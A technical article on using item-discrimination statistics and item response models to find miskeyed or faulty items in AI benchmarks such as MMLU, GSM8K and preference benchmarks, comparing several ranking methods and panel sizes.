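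On ordinary tests the effect is milder. About 8% of the questions on one 195-question test in DiBattista and Kurzawa's sample had negative discrimination. Rescoring without them would raise 96% of the students' scores, by 4.4 percentage points on average for the top quarter and 1.3 for the bottom quarter. *Explanation-by-Example Based on Item Response Theory* (2022) reports that every classifier tested did better on the positively discriminating cases alone. Lunz, in *Deleting Items Improves Reliability on Multiple Choice Examinations*, observes that dropping poorly performing questions from certification exams makes the scores more reliable.

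All three results are partly true by construction. Negatively discriminating items are those that strong respondents tend to miss, so dropping them is bound to help strong respondents, and reliability here measures how well the items agree with one another. The gains therefore cannot show that the dropped items were wrong. Repeating the procedure may also remove sound items. For example, if a mechanics test contains a few good questions on the history of physics, each round may drop more of them, until the score measures problem-solving alone.

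### How far chance can move a correlation

A correlation from a sample of respondents differs from the value that an unlimited number of similar respondents would give. When the true value is near zero, the standard error is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}},$$

where n is the number of respondents. That is 0.10 for 100 respondents and 0.30 for 12. An item with a true correlation of 0.10 and 100 respondents sits one standard error above zero, so its measured correlation will be negative about 16% of the time. The table extends this to other sample sizes and to a better item, with a true correlation of 0.25, which is the average that DiBattista and Kurzawa found.

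| Respondents | Standard error near zero | Chance of a negative result if the true value is 0.10 | Chance of a negative result if the true value is 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.30 | 37% | 20% |
| 30 | 0.19 | 30% | 9% |
| 66 | 0.12 | 21% | 2% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 16% | 0.6% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 2% | practically none |

With 12 respondents, one in five ordinary items appears to have negative discrimination. If someone tests a benchmark on a dozen AI models and lists the items with negative discrimination, most of them will be on the list by chance.

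A confidence interval makes this visible for each item. The usual method converts r to

$$z=\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},$$

takes 1.96/√(n−3) either side of z, and converts the two ends back. Chiavaroli (2017), in *Negatively-Worded Multiple Choice Questions*, describes a question from an optometry licensing exam whose key had a correlation of −0.27 among 72 candidates. The 95% interval runs from −0.47 to −0.04, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With 12 candidates the same −0.27 would have an interval from −0.73 to +0.36, and no one could say whether the question was good or bad.

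### Testing thousands of items

The interval for the optometry question is weaker evidence than it looks, because the question was singled out from 235 on the exam for its odd result. If all 235 had a true correlation of zero, chance alone would give two or three of them a value of −0.27 or lower. Most real questions have positive correlations, so the expected number is smaller, but it still grows with the number of questions.

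If 100 models answered a benchmark of 10,000 items, and every item had a true correlation of 0.10 with ability, about 1,600 items would have negative estimated correlations. Flagging only items whose whole 95% interval lies below zero would cut the false flags to about 16. If the items were unrelated to ability, the same rule would falsely flag 250 of them, which might be more than the number of items with wrong answer keys.

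The strictest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable chance of error by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false flags at 5%, an item would be flagged only if its p-value (here, the chance of a correlation at least that negative if the true value were zero) were 0.000005 or less. With 100 respondents, that means a correlation below about −0.42. This threshold would miss the invented miskeyed item, at −0.26, and many real ones.

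The procedure that Benjamini and Hochberg published in 1995 suits this job better because it limits the share of flags that are false. The analyst chooses a tolerable share q and sorts the m items by p-value, smallest first. They then find the last item whose p-value is no greater than its position times q/m, and flag that item and every item before it. With 10,000 items and q = 0.20, the threshold for the hundredth item is a p-value of 0.002, which with 100 respondents corresponds to a correlation of about −0.28. If the procedure flags a hundred items, about 20 of them should be false alarms. That is reasonable when a specialist spends only a few minutes on each false alarm, but it would be far too many if the analyst planned to change keys automatically.

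Adding respondents helps more than any choice of correction. With 400 respondents, a correlation of only −0.14 gives the same p-value of 0.002. But the respondents have to be reasonably independent, and AI models often aren't. Ten versions of one model provide less information than ten unrelated models, so the formulas above give intervals that are too narrow.

### The MMLU items

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) applies these measures to real benchmarks, using OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 AI models. One analysis covers 567 MMLU questions that 66 models from before November 2023 had answered. The researchers computed the item-rest correlation for each question and drew the key's trace line for three of them, with the models divided into six equal groups.

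Item 496 had a correlation of 0.84. With 66 models, the 95% interval is roughly 0.75 to 0.90, so this question clearly separates strong models from weak ones. Items 55 and 374 had correlations near zero or below it, and some models that did well on the rest of the benchmark did worse on these two. With this many models, the standard error near zero is 0.12, so a measured value of zero would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from −0.24 to +0.24. A near-zero result therefore justifies reading the question but gives little reason to suspect the answer key in particular.

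The paper also compares MMLU with MMLU-Pro, a later version with added distractors and expert review, intended to make it harder and less noisy. The MMLU-Pro data cover 1,000 questions and 72 models from after June 2024. Discrimination is undefined for 22 of the questions because every model got the same score on them. The rest are grouped below by difficulty, p, where a low value means a hard item.

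| Difficulty (p) | MMLU: items | MMLU: mean discrimination | MMLU-Pro: items | MMLU-Pro: mean discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 144 | −0.02 | 86 | 0.06 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 172 | 0.14 | 86 | 0.29 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 175 | 0.42 | 152 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 74 | 0.46 | 281 | 0.59 |
| 0.8 and above | 2 | 0.38 | 373 | 0.50 |

MMLU-Pro has the higher average in every row, although the difference in the 0.4 to 0.6 row could easily be chance, and the last row has only two MMLU items, too few for a comparison. The average over all items is 0.46 for MMLU-Pro and 0.23 for MMLU. Much of that gap arises because the newer models found most of MMLU-Pro easy, and very hard items discriminate poorly on both tests. If MMLU-Pro had the same mix of item difficulties as MMLU, its average would be about 0.33, leaving less than half of the gap. The different models may explain part of the rest, as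 the paper acknowledges.

The first row matters most for finding majority errors. On 144 of the 567 MMLU questions, about a quarter, fewer than one model in five chose the key. Random guessing among four options would pick the key more often, so something was drawing these models to other answers. Discrimination averages about zero across these questions, so overall the stronger models chose the key no more often than the weaker ones. Some of the questions will be hard ones that involve popular misconceptions, and others will have wrong keys.

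To check how stable the MMLU-Pro figures are, the researchers repeatedly drew 72 models at random, with replacement, from a larger pool of 122. The correlations had an average standard error of 0.07. That is lower than the 0.12 expected near zero, partly because the error shrinks as a correlation moves away from zero. The researchers also left out each developer's models in turn, and the items kept almost the same order. This suggests the order as a whole is stable, but a correlation close to zero can change sign without moving far in the ranking. The researchers add that neither check proves the models are independent, since they may share training data or ancestry. Five developers supplied 85 of the 122 models.

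### The customary cut-offs

Guides for teachers usually recommend a minimum discrimination above zero. Most authors, according to DiBattista and Kurzawa, want at least 0.20, though Kehoe accepts 0.15 and others want 0.25. UT Austin rates 0.40 or higher as very good, 0.30 to 0.39 as good, 0.20 to 0.29 as fairly good and anything lower as poor, and advises removing items near or below zero.

These grades are finer than most data can support. An item with a measured discrimination of 0.25 among 100 respondents has a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.43, which stretches from "poor" to "very good". UT Austin warns that the results are tentative and depend on the type and number of students, but the cut-offs don't adjust for either.

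A fixed cut-off for the item-rest correlation also penalises hard items. Suppose that success on an item depends on a normally distributed skill that has a correlation of 0.4 with the rest score. The item-rest correlation will be 0.32 if half the respondents succeed but only 0.19 if 5% do, even though the item tracks the skill equally well. DiBattista and Kurzawa's data show the same pattern. Of the questions that 50% to 59% of students got right, 84% reached 0.20. Of those that 20% to 29% got right, 42% did, and no question that fewer than 10% got right reached it. A cut-off of 0.20 would therefore send many sound items for review when most respondents get them wrong. The slope a is a fairer measure here because the item response model estimates difficulty separately, although it needs more respondents.

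An acceptable discrimination value also doesn't prove that an item is sound. *Unfair items detection in educational measurement* (2012) notes that many manuals recommend discarding items with negative correlations, and argues that this rule misses some unfair items whose correlations are positive. The invented item with two defensible answers is an example.

A discrimination of 0.20 is a useful target for someone assembling a test, who has spare questions and can discard some good ones. For finding wrong keys, it is better to flag items whose discrimination is negative by more than chance would explain, after correcting for the number of items. Items with near-zero discrimination are also flagged if they have a distractor that attracts strong respondents.

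### Sound items that discriminate badly

Wrong keys produce negative discrimination. Chen and colleagues tested this by training 12 classifiers on tasks such as telling handwritten 3s from 5s, then reversing the recorded answers for 20% of the test cases. Most of the cases with negative discrimination were ones they had altered, and when they altered no cases, none had it. Negative discrimination was a much less reliable sign of a wrong key when the classifiers had also been trained on wrongly labelled examples.

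But the experiment had only one kind of fault to find. On real tests, a clearly negative result can have other causes.

**Negatively worded questions.** The optometry question above asked which eye condition was LEAST likely to benefit from tinted lenses. Experts confirmed that the key, hemianopia, was correct and thought the question was easy. Of the 72 candidates, 69% chose it, but they were weaker overall than those who didn't. Another 17% chose retinitis pigmentosa, a condition for which tinted lenses are especially suitable, and that option had a correlation of +0.27. Chiavaroli attributes this to well-prepared candidates connecting the lenses with the condition they help and losing sight of the word "least", even though it was in capitals.

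A question for first-year medical students shows a milder form of the same thing. It asked which statement about muscle injury was NOT CORRECT. In 2006, 77% of 296 students chose the key (correlation 0.07), and in 2010, 77% of 84 students did (correlation 0.06). The examiners checked the key and found it correct. The best student in the 2010 class missed only this question out of 100.

Averages over a whole exam can hide problems with negatively worded questions. In one exam that 292 students took, the 59 positively worded and 41 negatively worded questions had the same average discrimination, 0.27, but 19% of the positive questions and 29% of the negative ones fell below 0.20. Another year's exam showed a similar gap (18% and 31%). With so few questions, the gap is only suggestive. Nobody asked the students what they had been thinking, and Chiavaroli says that the examples do not prove that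 missing the negative is always the reason. Still, an analyst can search flagged items for "not", "except" and "least" in seconds, and a match gives the specialist something specific to look for.

A sound item can discriminate badly because it draws on a different skill from the rest of the test, like the history question in a mechanics test. According to the University of Washington guide, discrimination values are likely to be lower on tests that cover a wide range of content. One remedy is to compute the rest score from items in the same subject, but subject labels may not match the skills involved. When the OpenEval researchers looked for groups of MMLU-Pro items on which models succeeded or failed together, the groups seemed to reflect kinds of reasoning more than subjects, so two psychology questions could belong to different groups.

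A second skill can also make discrimination look better than it should. *Item discrimination: When more is worse* argues that a very high value can be a sign that an item gives able people an extra advantage by also rewarding an unwanted skill that goes along with ability. The OpenEval researchers found a related problem in bAbI Task 15, a set of small deduction puzzles such as "Wolves are afraid of mice. Emily is a wolf. What is Emily afraid of?" The items clustered by answer, with one cluster made up entirely of puzzles whose answer was "sheep" and another almost entirely of puzzles whose answer was "wolf". A model that tends to answer "wolf" would do well on the second cluster without deducing anything.

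**Respondents who are too alike.** If everyone who takes a test has nearly the same ability, the differences between their scores are mostly luck, and no item can rank them. Suppose an item has a correlation of r in a varied group, and the analyst tests a group whose abilities spread only u times as widely. The expected correlation falls to about

$$r'=\frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1-r^2+u^2r^2}}.$$

An item with a correlation of 0.40 drops to 0.21 if the spread of respondents' scores halves, and to 0.11 if it falls to a quarter. At 0.11, about one such item in seven would appear negative by chance with 100 respondents. Narrow spreads are common with benchmarks, because an evaluator interested in the newest models may test only those, and they often score within a few points of one another. Adding some older and weaker models restores the spread. A narrow range can also produce a negative correlation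 that is real within that range, as it could on Sadler's question about the seasons, where the key's trace line dips among school students before it rises.

When a classifier must sort items into two classes and one class is much larger, correctly labeled items can show negative discrimination. For example, the ilpd data cover 583 people, 416 of whom are liver patients. A useless classifier that always answers "liver patient" scores 71%, while a better one that is right 65% of the time in each class scores only 65%. On the 167 people without liver disease, the higher-scoring classifier is always wrong and the lower-scoring one is usually right, so those items will tend to show negative discrimination. Scoring each classifier by the average of its success rates in the two classes solves the problem in this example, because the useless one then gets 50% and the better one 65%.

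It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Cardoso and colleagues suggest imbalance as a possible cause of the negative values in the ilpd data, but they did not test it there. Across their 60 data sets, average discrimination tended to be higher when the smallest class was smaller (correlation −0.24), the opposite of what we would expect if imbalance were a main cause of negative discrimination. This is only weak evidence against imbalance as a main cause, because the correlation has a standard error of 0.13 and data sets with many classes have a small smallest class even when they are balanced. An analyst who finds that most of the flagged cases belong to the rarer class should rescore the classifiers before sending any of those cases to a specialist.

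## Ranking suspect benchmark items from the answers of many AI models

A classroom test has hundreds of students and a few dozen questions, while an AI benchmark has far more questions than respondents. In one of the studies below, 90 models answered 997 questions from GSM8K. Each model's average score has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points, so an analyst knows quite well which models are strong. But each question's discrimination is estimated from only 90 models, so its standard error is about 0.11 when the discrimination is near zero. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that even 100 test-takers are typically too few for item response theory in human testing, but there the tester can easily recruit more. An analyst of AI models has to wait for companies to release new ones, and many of those share training data with the old ones.

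The records often contain less information, too. GSM8K asks for a number, and a program compares the model's number with the key. The result is a table of ones and zeros with no distractors to count. This scoring also adds a new kind of fault, because the program can mark a right answer wrong.

With so many items and so few respondents, significance tests on single items miss many faulty ones, as the corrections in the previous section showed. The methods below instead rank the items, and specialists review them from the top of the list for as long as they have time. Such a ranking can be judged by its precision, the share of the items reviewed so far that turn out to be faulty. Precision at 50 is that share among the first 50.

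### Correlations between pairs of items

Truong and colleagues start from the common practice of reporting a model's performance on a benchmark as one average score. Suppose that average really does contain everything the answers can reveal about the model's ability. They show that the items must then follow the Rasch model, which is the previous section's two-parameter model with the same slope for every item:

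$$P(\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-b)}}$$

In this model, a stronger respondent has a better chance of answering each item correctly. Success on any two items therefore rises with the same ability, so the two cannot be negatively correlated across a varied group of AI models. If two items are negatively correlated, either one of them is faulty or the benchmark measures more than one ability.

They turn this into three signals for each item:

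- the average tetrachoric correlation between the item and every other item
- the item's scalability coefficient, which adds up its covariances with the other items and divides the sum by its standard error if the items were unrelated
- the item-total correlation, which is the item-rest correlation with the item left in the score

The tetrachoric correlation treats a right or wrong answer as the visible result of a hidden, continuous level of performance, and estimates how closely the two hidden levels go together. A common approximation needs only four counts. If n₁₁ models got both items right, n₀₀ got both wrong, and n₁₀ and n₀₁ got only one of them right, then

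$$r_{tet}\approx\cos\left(\frac{\pi}{1+\sqrt{n_{11}n_{00}/(n_{10}n_{01})}}\right).$$

With 90 models and counts of 40, 30, 10 and 10, this gives 0.76, while the ordinary correlation between the two columns of ones and zeros is 0.55. The gap is wider when one item is easy and the other is hard. If 90% of the models get one item right and 10% get the other right, the ordinary correlation cannot exceed 0.11.

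The researchers checked the signals against an earlier audit of GSM8K, in which Vendrow and colleagues had marked 88 of the 997 questions as ambiguous or wrongly keyed. All three signals found those questions sooner than two simple baselines did. One baseline ranked questions by how much the models' answers varied, and the other used Fleiss' kappa, an index of agreement among respondents. Each signal missed some marked questions, and the three signals found different ones. Starting with the questions that all three signals flagged turned up more marked questions early on but fewer in the end than starting with the questions that any signal flagged.

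They then used the tetrachoric correlation to pick 50 questions from each of nine benchmarks. The models' answers came from HELM, a public leaderboard that stores each model's responses.

| Benchmark | Models | Items | Who reviewed the 50 flagged items |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 90 | 997 | A psychologist who specialises in mathematics assessment |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 79 | 271 | The same psychologist |
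| AIR-Bench (safety and policy) | 41 | 5,693 | One of the benchmark's original authors |
| ThaiExam | 40 | 560 | A native Thai speaker |
| MedQA (medical board exams) | 91 | 998 | Two licensed medical professionals |
| MMLU clinical knowledge | 79 | 252 | The same two |
| MMLU professional medicine | 79 | 261 | The same two |
| OpenbookQA (common sense) | 91 | 500 | Checked against public sources such as Wikipedia |
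| Five other MMLU subjects | 79 | 565 | Checked against public sources such as Wikipedia |

The headline precision of up to 84% comes from the best of the nine benchmarks, where reviewers confirmed faults in 42 of the 50 flagged questions. The nine figures are hard to compare because the reviewers checked a much larger share of the small benchmarks. Fifty questions are a fifth of the clinical knowledge set but less than 1% of AIR-Bench.

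"Faulty" here covers ambiguous questions, wrong keys and grading errors. For a GSM8K question about the price of some popsicles and ice cream bars, the grading program accepted "$7" but marked "$7.00" wrong. On ThaiExam, the software that read the exam papers from images misread the Thai numeral seven as the similar-looking three, so a question with the answer seven no longer had it as an option. One AIR-Bench prompt was a request for a story about a scheming South Asian "bird", slang for a woman. Models that missed the slang and wrote about birds got better marks for avoiding a stereotype, which is how a question can favour weaker models.

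Grading errors may account for much of the precision, at least on GSM8K. In a separate review of the benchmark's first 100 questions, the researchers found about 30 invalid. Around 28 of these were grading errors, one was ambiguous and one had a wrong key. If those 100 are typical, an expert would find about 30% of GSM8K questions invalid without any ranking, so the precision of a flagged list should be compared with that rate rather than the 9% that the earlier audit marked. Grading errors are worth fixing, but they are not cases where most respondents are wrong.

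### Signed isotonic R²

Truong and colleagues average a correlation over all pairs of items. Hardy, Gilbert and Domingue (2026), in *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients*, keep the idea of comparing items in pairs but change what they average. (Hardy and Domingue also worked on the earlier study.) Their index, signed isotonic R², starts from isotonic regression, which finds the curve that best predicts one quantity from another on the sole condition that the curve never changes direction. For items i and j it works like this:

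1. Find the never-falling function of the score on i that predicts the score on j with the smallest squared error.
2. Find the best never-rising function in the same way, and keep whichever of the two has the smaller error.
3. Compute R², the share of the variance in j's scores that the chosen function explains.
4. Give R² a plus sign if the function rises and a minus sign if it falls.
5. Average the result over all the other items j. The items with the lowest averages go to the top of the review queue.

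As an example of the fitting in step 1, suppose item i gives 0, 1 or 2 points, and the models with those scores average 0.2, 0.5 and 0.4 on item j. The drop from 0.5 to 0.4 breaks the condition, so the procedure merges the last two groups and assigns them their joint average, which is 0.45 if they are the same size.

The steps above follow the paper's appendix, which fits both a rising and a falling function. The main text describes a shorter version that fits only the rising function and takes the sign from Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. Taken literally, that version can't give a negative value when items are scored right or wrong. The best rising fit to a falling relationship is a flat line, which explains none of the variation, so a miskeyed item would score zero.

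The appendix also gives a shortcut for right-or-wrong items. The index for a pair is the square of their ordinary correlation, φ, with the sign of φ restored. In the first section's table of six respondents and five questions, Q5, which only the two weakest respondents got right, has a φ of −1 with Q1, −0.25 with Q2 and −0.5 with each of Q3 and Q4. The signed squares are −1, −0.06, −0.25 and −0.25, and their average is −0.39, the lowest of the five questions. Nothing is wrong with Q1, but its average is also slightly negative, at −0.11, because Q5 is one of only four questions in it. On a benchmark with a thousand items, one bad item would hardly change another item's average.

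Hardy and colleagues attribute part of the index's success to its ability to detect nonlinear relationships. That can be true for items with several possible scores, but the relationship between two right-or-wrong items is always linear because there are only two points to connect. On those items, the index differs from a plain average of φ only in squaring each φ, which shrinks small correlations much more than large ones. A φ of 0.1 contributes 0.01 and a φ of 0.5 contributes 0.25. Small correlations among 50 or 90 models are mostly noise, so this probably helps.

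The squaring also has a drawback, because two items of very different difficulty can't have a high φ. An item that nearly every model misses will therefore have a low average even if it is sound, just as it has a low item-rest correlation.

The researchers compared their index with many others by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad item ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. A random order scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. With 900 good items and an AUC of 0.87, the average bad item ranks below about 117 good ones.

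| Index | MMLU high-school maths | GSM8K | Five MMLU subjects | Human tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed isotonic R² | 0.908 | 0.873 | 0.861 | 0.983 |
| Average φ with other items | 0.889 | 0.872 | 0.865 | 0.917 |
| Average tetrachoric correlation | 0.765 | 0.872 | 0.866 | 0.896 |
| Item-rest correlation | 0.789 | 0.870 | 0.871 | 0.896 |
| IRT slope, a | 0.711 | 0.873 | 0.837 | 0.917 |

On GSM8K all five indices do equally well, and symmetric uncertainty, a measure from information theory, does marginally better, with an AUC of 0.879. On the five MMLU subjects the item-rest correlation is ahead by only 0.01. With about 90 bad items among 1,000, an AUC near 0.87 has a standard error of roughly 0.02, so gaps of 0.01 mean little.

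The new index beats the item-rest correlation by 0.12 and the IRT slope by 0.20 on high-school maths. Most of that advantage comes from comparing items in pairs, since the plain average of φ reaches 0.889. High-school maths is a small benchmark, so a few bad items could change the result a lot.

The human column is even weaker evidence because it covers two tests, a 31-item test with one known bad item and a 20-item test that 106 people took.

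Another test used 20 random samples of 50 models and 200 items from each AI benchmark to imitate the shortage of respondents. The researchers ranked more than 100 statistics by AUC in each sample. Signed isotonic R² had the best average rank, 12.7, followed by the 75th percentile of an item's tetrachoric correlations with the others (14.0) and the IRT slope (19.3). The item-rest correlation averaged 50.7, mostly because it did badly on high-school maths. Some statistics from factor analysis did better than all of these on high-school maths but much worse on MMLU. The new index also came first among the pairwise indices in 5,600 further samples with 8 to 512 items and varying numbers of models.

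The labels may favour pairwise indices. The list of bad items came partly from Truong and colleagues, whose experts read the questions that a pairwise correlation had flagged. Experts may never have reviewed bad items of other kinds, which the test would then count as good. Even so, pairwise indices did not outperform the item-rest correlation on the five MMLU subjects.

Computing time is a minor consideration. Computing all the pairwise statistics except the tetrachoric one took 4 to 22 seconds per benchmark, and fitting the two-parameter model took 5 to 25 seconds. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items, so for very large benchmarks Hardy and colleagues suggest comparing each item with a fixed-size sample of the others.

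### The four-parameter model and the forced ceiling

Land and Daniel Bikel, both at the AI company Writer, use a full item response model. Their study is by far the largest of the three, covering 114 AI models from 2023 to 2026 and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice tests in mathematics and science. The other four are preference benchmarks, which show a conversation with two or more possible replies and record which is best. On these, the models grade AI outputs, and the answer key is an earlier verdict from a person or an automatic rule.

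The four-parameter model adds two numbers to the previous section's two-parameter one:

$$P(\theta)=c+(d-c)\,\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The floor, c, is the chance that a very weak respondent matches the key. Guessing among four options would give 0.25, but a popular distractor can lower it. The ceiling, d, is the chance that an extremely strong respondent matches the key. For a sound item it is close to 1, or slightly lower if strong respondents sometimes slip. When the key is wrong, strong respondents keep choosing another answer, so the fitted ceiling is low.

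Fitting everything at once would involve about 80,000 unknowns, and the wrong keys would distort the ability scale that the method depends on. Land and Bikel therefore work in stages:

1. Remove 137 items on which the models' most common answer was a tie or invalid, and 1,685 on which all the models except the six reward models gave the same answer. (A reward model is one that companies train to score other models' replies.) This leaves 19,164 items.
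2. Estimate each model's ability from the 16,300 items whose item-rest correlation exceeds 0.20. At this stage c stays at the guessing rate, d at 1, and the items in each subject group share one slope.
3. Hold the abilities fixed and fit a, b and c for each of the 19,164 items twice, once with d forced to 1 and once with d forced to 0.
4. Subtract one fit from the other to get the item's score, and rank the items from the highest score down.

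The score is

$$\Delta\ell=\ell(d=0)-\ell(d=1),$$

where ℓ is the average log-likelihood per model, the logarithm of the probability that the fitted curve gives to the answer each model actually gave. Values nearer zero mean a better fit. With d = 1 the curve can only rise with ability, or stay flat. With d = 0 it can only fall or stay flat. A positive Δℓ therefore means that a falling curve fits the answers better than a rising one.

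The five invented items from the section on distractors show how the score behaves. The calculation below assumes that all respondents within each third have the same ability.

| Item | Share choosing the key (bottom, middle, top third) | Δℓ |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0.30, 0.55, 0.85 | −0.11 |
| Misconception | 0.10, 0.20, 0.60 | −0.11 |
| Miskeyed | 0.30, 0.20, 0.05 | +0.04 |
| Trap | 0.30, 0.25, 0.15 | +0.01 |
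| Two defensible answers | 0.20, 0.35, 0.45 | −0.02 |

The miskeyed item ranks first and the trap item second, so Δℓ doesn't separate them any better than the earlier indices did. It also gives the misconception item the same value as the healthy one. The item with two defensible answers has a negative score, but it is close enough to zero that a reviewer who read slightly past the positive scores would reach it.

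The fitted ceiling d would be a poor way for Land and Bikel to rank the items, because 12,357 of the 19,164 items had a ceiling above 0.999 and 151 had one below 0.001, so it barely separates the items within either group. The free fit also sometimes stops at a poor solution. It gave one mislabeled item a ceiling of 0.73, which looks only mildly suspicious, although a falling curve fitted that item's answers better.

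Fixing c at the guessing rate worsened the results more than any other change the researchers made to the item-fit settings. Estimating abilities only from the better-behaved items had a smaller effect, raising precision among the top 200 from 92% to 95%.

### How well the score works

To measure precision, the researchers needed to know which keys were wrong, so they had GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, label items as correct, mislabeled or subjective (both answers are acceptable). For GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, they instead assumed that all keys were correct. The table compares Δℓ with other ways of ranking the same items. It leaves out subjective items, so "95%" means that 190 of the first 200 remaining items had a wrong key.

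| Ranking by | Precision in top 100 | Precision in top 200 | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Δℓ | 98% | 95% | 0.84 |
| Share of the ten strongest models that disagree with the key | 89% | 91.5% | 0.76 |
| Low item-rest correlation | 98% | 88% | 0.69 |
| Low slope in the two-parameter model | 95% | 72.5% | 0.64 |
| GLAD | 94% | 81.5% | 0.62 |
| Share of all models that disagree with the key | 80% | 73.5% | 0.53 |

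Average precision summarises the whole queue by averaging the precision at each point where a mislabeled item appears. GLAD is a 2009 method that estimates grader ability and item difficulty together from a table of votes.

For a team that will read only 100 items, the item-rest correlation works as well as Δℓ and doesn't require fitting a model. But at 200 items its precision falls to 88%, and its average precision is well below that of Δℓ. Disagreement among the ten strongest models has a higher average precision than most of the alternatives, although it ignores the other 104 models. Disagreement among all 114 models is the worst ranking in the table, because it also picks up every hard item that weak models miss.

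Precision does not measure how many faulty items the queue misses. Δℓ was positive for 874 items, and GPT-5.4 classified 81% of those as mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest. So about 700 faulty items had a positive score and roughly 550 did not. Reviewing only the items with positive scores would find slightly more than half of the faulty ones.

All these numbers depend on GPT-5.4's verdicts. Before deciding, it read up to three strong models' arguments for the key and up to three for the leading alternative. But GPT-5.4 is a strong model, and Δℓ is high when strong models reject the key. If strong models make the same mistake on a sound item, the item will move up the queue, and GPT-5.4 may well make that mistake too. Removing GPT-5.4 from the panel of 114 hardly changed the ranking, which rules out the simplest form of circularity but, as Land and Bikel say, not biases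 that the whole panel shares. When they read the top of the queue themselves, they found that GPT-5.4 detected many real failures but sometimes judged a key correct where "subjective" would have been more accurate. The 95% is best read as the rate at which a very capable model agrees that the key is wrong.

Some evidence doesn't come from GPT-5.4. The experts who wrote and checked GPQA took great care over its keys, and only one of its 165 questions appears in the top 200. Five more have positive scores and are discussed in the section on false alarms. Flagged items are also more common where one would expect careless keys. In the hard chat questions of RM-Bench, a preference benchmark, 32% of the fitted items had positive scores, compared with under 1% of the multiple-choice GSM8K questions. RM-Bench builds some of its items by rule, pairing a deliberately short reply, which is keyed as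 better, with a detailed reply that contains a planted error. In some of these pairs, the detail missing from the short reply matters more than the error in the detailed one.

In another preference item, about business etiquette in Japan, the reply marked as preferred in the key includes the claim that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings.

A model may also have learned the wrong keys. On preference items that Δℓ flagged, the reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the key 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may overlap with the benchmarks, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to them, but they can't tell which. If several respondents have seen the key, they will be marked correct on miskeyed items, and if they also score well overall, those items will look less suspect than they are.

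### How many models are enough

Land and Bikel tested the effect of panel size by ranking the models by ability and keeping every second, fourth, eighth or sixteenth one. They then repeated the whole fit and measured precision in the top 100.

| Models in the panel | Δℓ | Disagreement among the ten strongest |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
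| 7 | 71% | 75% |

Halving the panel barely worsens the ranking. At 15 models Δℓ no longer has an advantage, and at seven the simpler method does better, though at that size the simpler method amounts to a vote of the whole panel. These conditions are favourable for a small panel, because taking every sixteenth model preserves the full range from weak to strong. A team with 15 recent models of similar ability would probably get worse results.

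Truong and colleagues found the same trend on GSM8K. As they added models, precision at 50 rose and varied less between random selections. It also rose as they included models from more organisations, larger models and newer models, but each of those steps added models as well as variety, so their experiment can't separate the two effects. They recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, with an update every quarter. Land and Bikel instead limited similarity by choosing a panel in which no two models' right and wrong answers had a correlation of 0.8 or more. Even so, they say that the effective number of independent respondents is below 114.

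Simulations can test estimation methods in a way real benchmarks can't, because the true properties of every item are known. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) generated artificial answers under 18,000 sets of conditions, using realistic item properties and ability distributions from six benchmarks. They then tried to recover the true values with four estimation methods used in recent benchmark studies. The two established methods, marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo, could become too slow to use on large benchmarks. The two faster methods, variational inference and a neural network, could handle them but gave unreliable results about items and rankings when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a bell curve.

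This is a problem for anyone who runs a standard IRT package on 20 models and sorts the items by slope. It applies less directly to Δℓ, which uses none of the four methods. Land and Bikel estimate abilities from thousands of items that share slopes, then fit one item at a time, which avoids the largest computation. They also hid 10% of the answers and predicted them from the rest. Their average log-loss (lower is better) was 0.271, against 0.339 for a forecast that used only each item's success rate. That supports the ability scale, but the fit was poorest in the groups with the most flagged items, and Jiang and colleagues' concern about unusual ability distributions remains. A panel with a cluster of weak open models, a cluster of frontier models and few in between gives little information about where a curve starts to fall.

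Some item properties can be estimated from fewer models than others. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) reports that difficulty estimates from 12 models stayed stable when the researchers left out any one of them. This is a lenient test, because each refit uses 11 of the 12 models, and it covers only difficulty. A wrong answer key shows up in how success on the item changes with ability, and 12 models give very little information about that.

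### Choosing a method

With fewer than about 15 models, it is sensible to list the items on which the strongest models agree on an answer other than the key. The analyst should judge each model's strength by a wide range of benchmarks, since a dozen results on one small test may rank the models badly. Fitting an item response model to the answers of so few models adds work and, according to Land and Bikel's figures, does not improve precision.

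Between about 15 and 50 models, Δℓ has a small advantage at best, and the item-rest correlation and signed isotonic R² are easier to compute and to explain to the specialists who will read the queue. The evidence for signed isotonic R² comes from panels of 50 models, and nobody in these studies tested it on much smaller ones. It therefore makes sense to compute both and look first at the items near the top of both lists.

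With about 60 or more models, Δℓ is the best choice for a long queue, provided there are enough items to establish the models' abilities. Land and Bikel had 16,300 items. On a benchmark of 250, an analyst can add the same models' answers from similar benchmarks or go back to signed isotonic R². No study has compared Δℓ and signed isotonic R² on the same items. The closest link between them is that both have been compared with the item-rest correlation. Signed isotonic R² clearly beat it on only one of three AI benchmarks, while Δℓ matched it at 100 items and beat it at 200.

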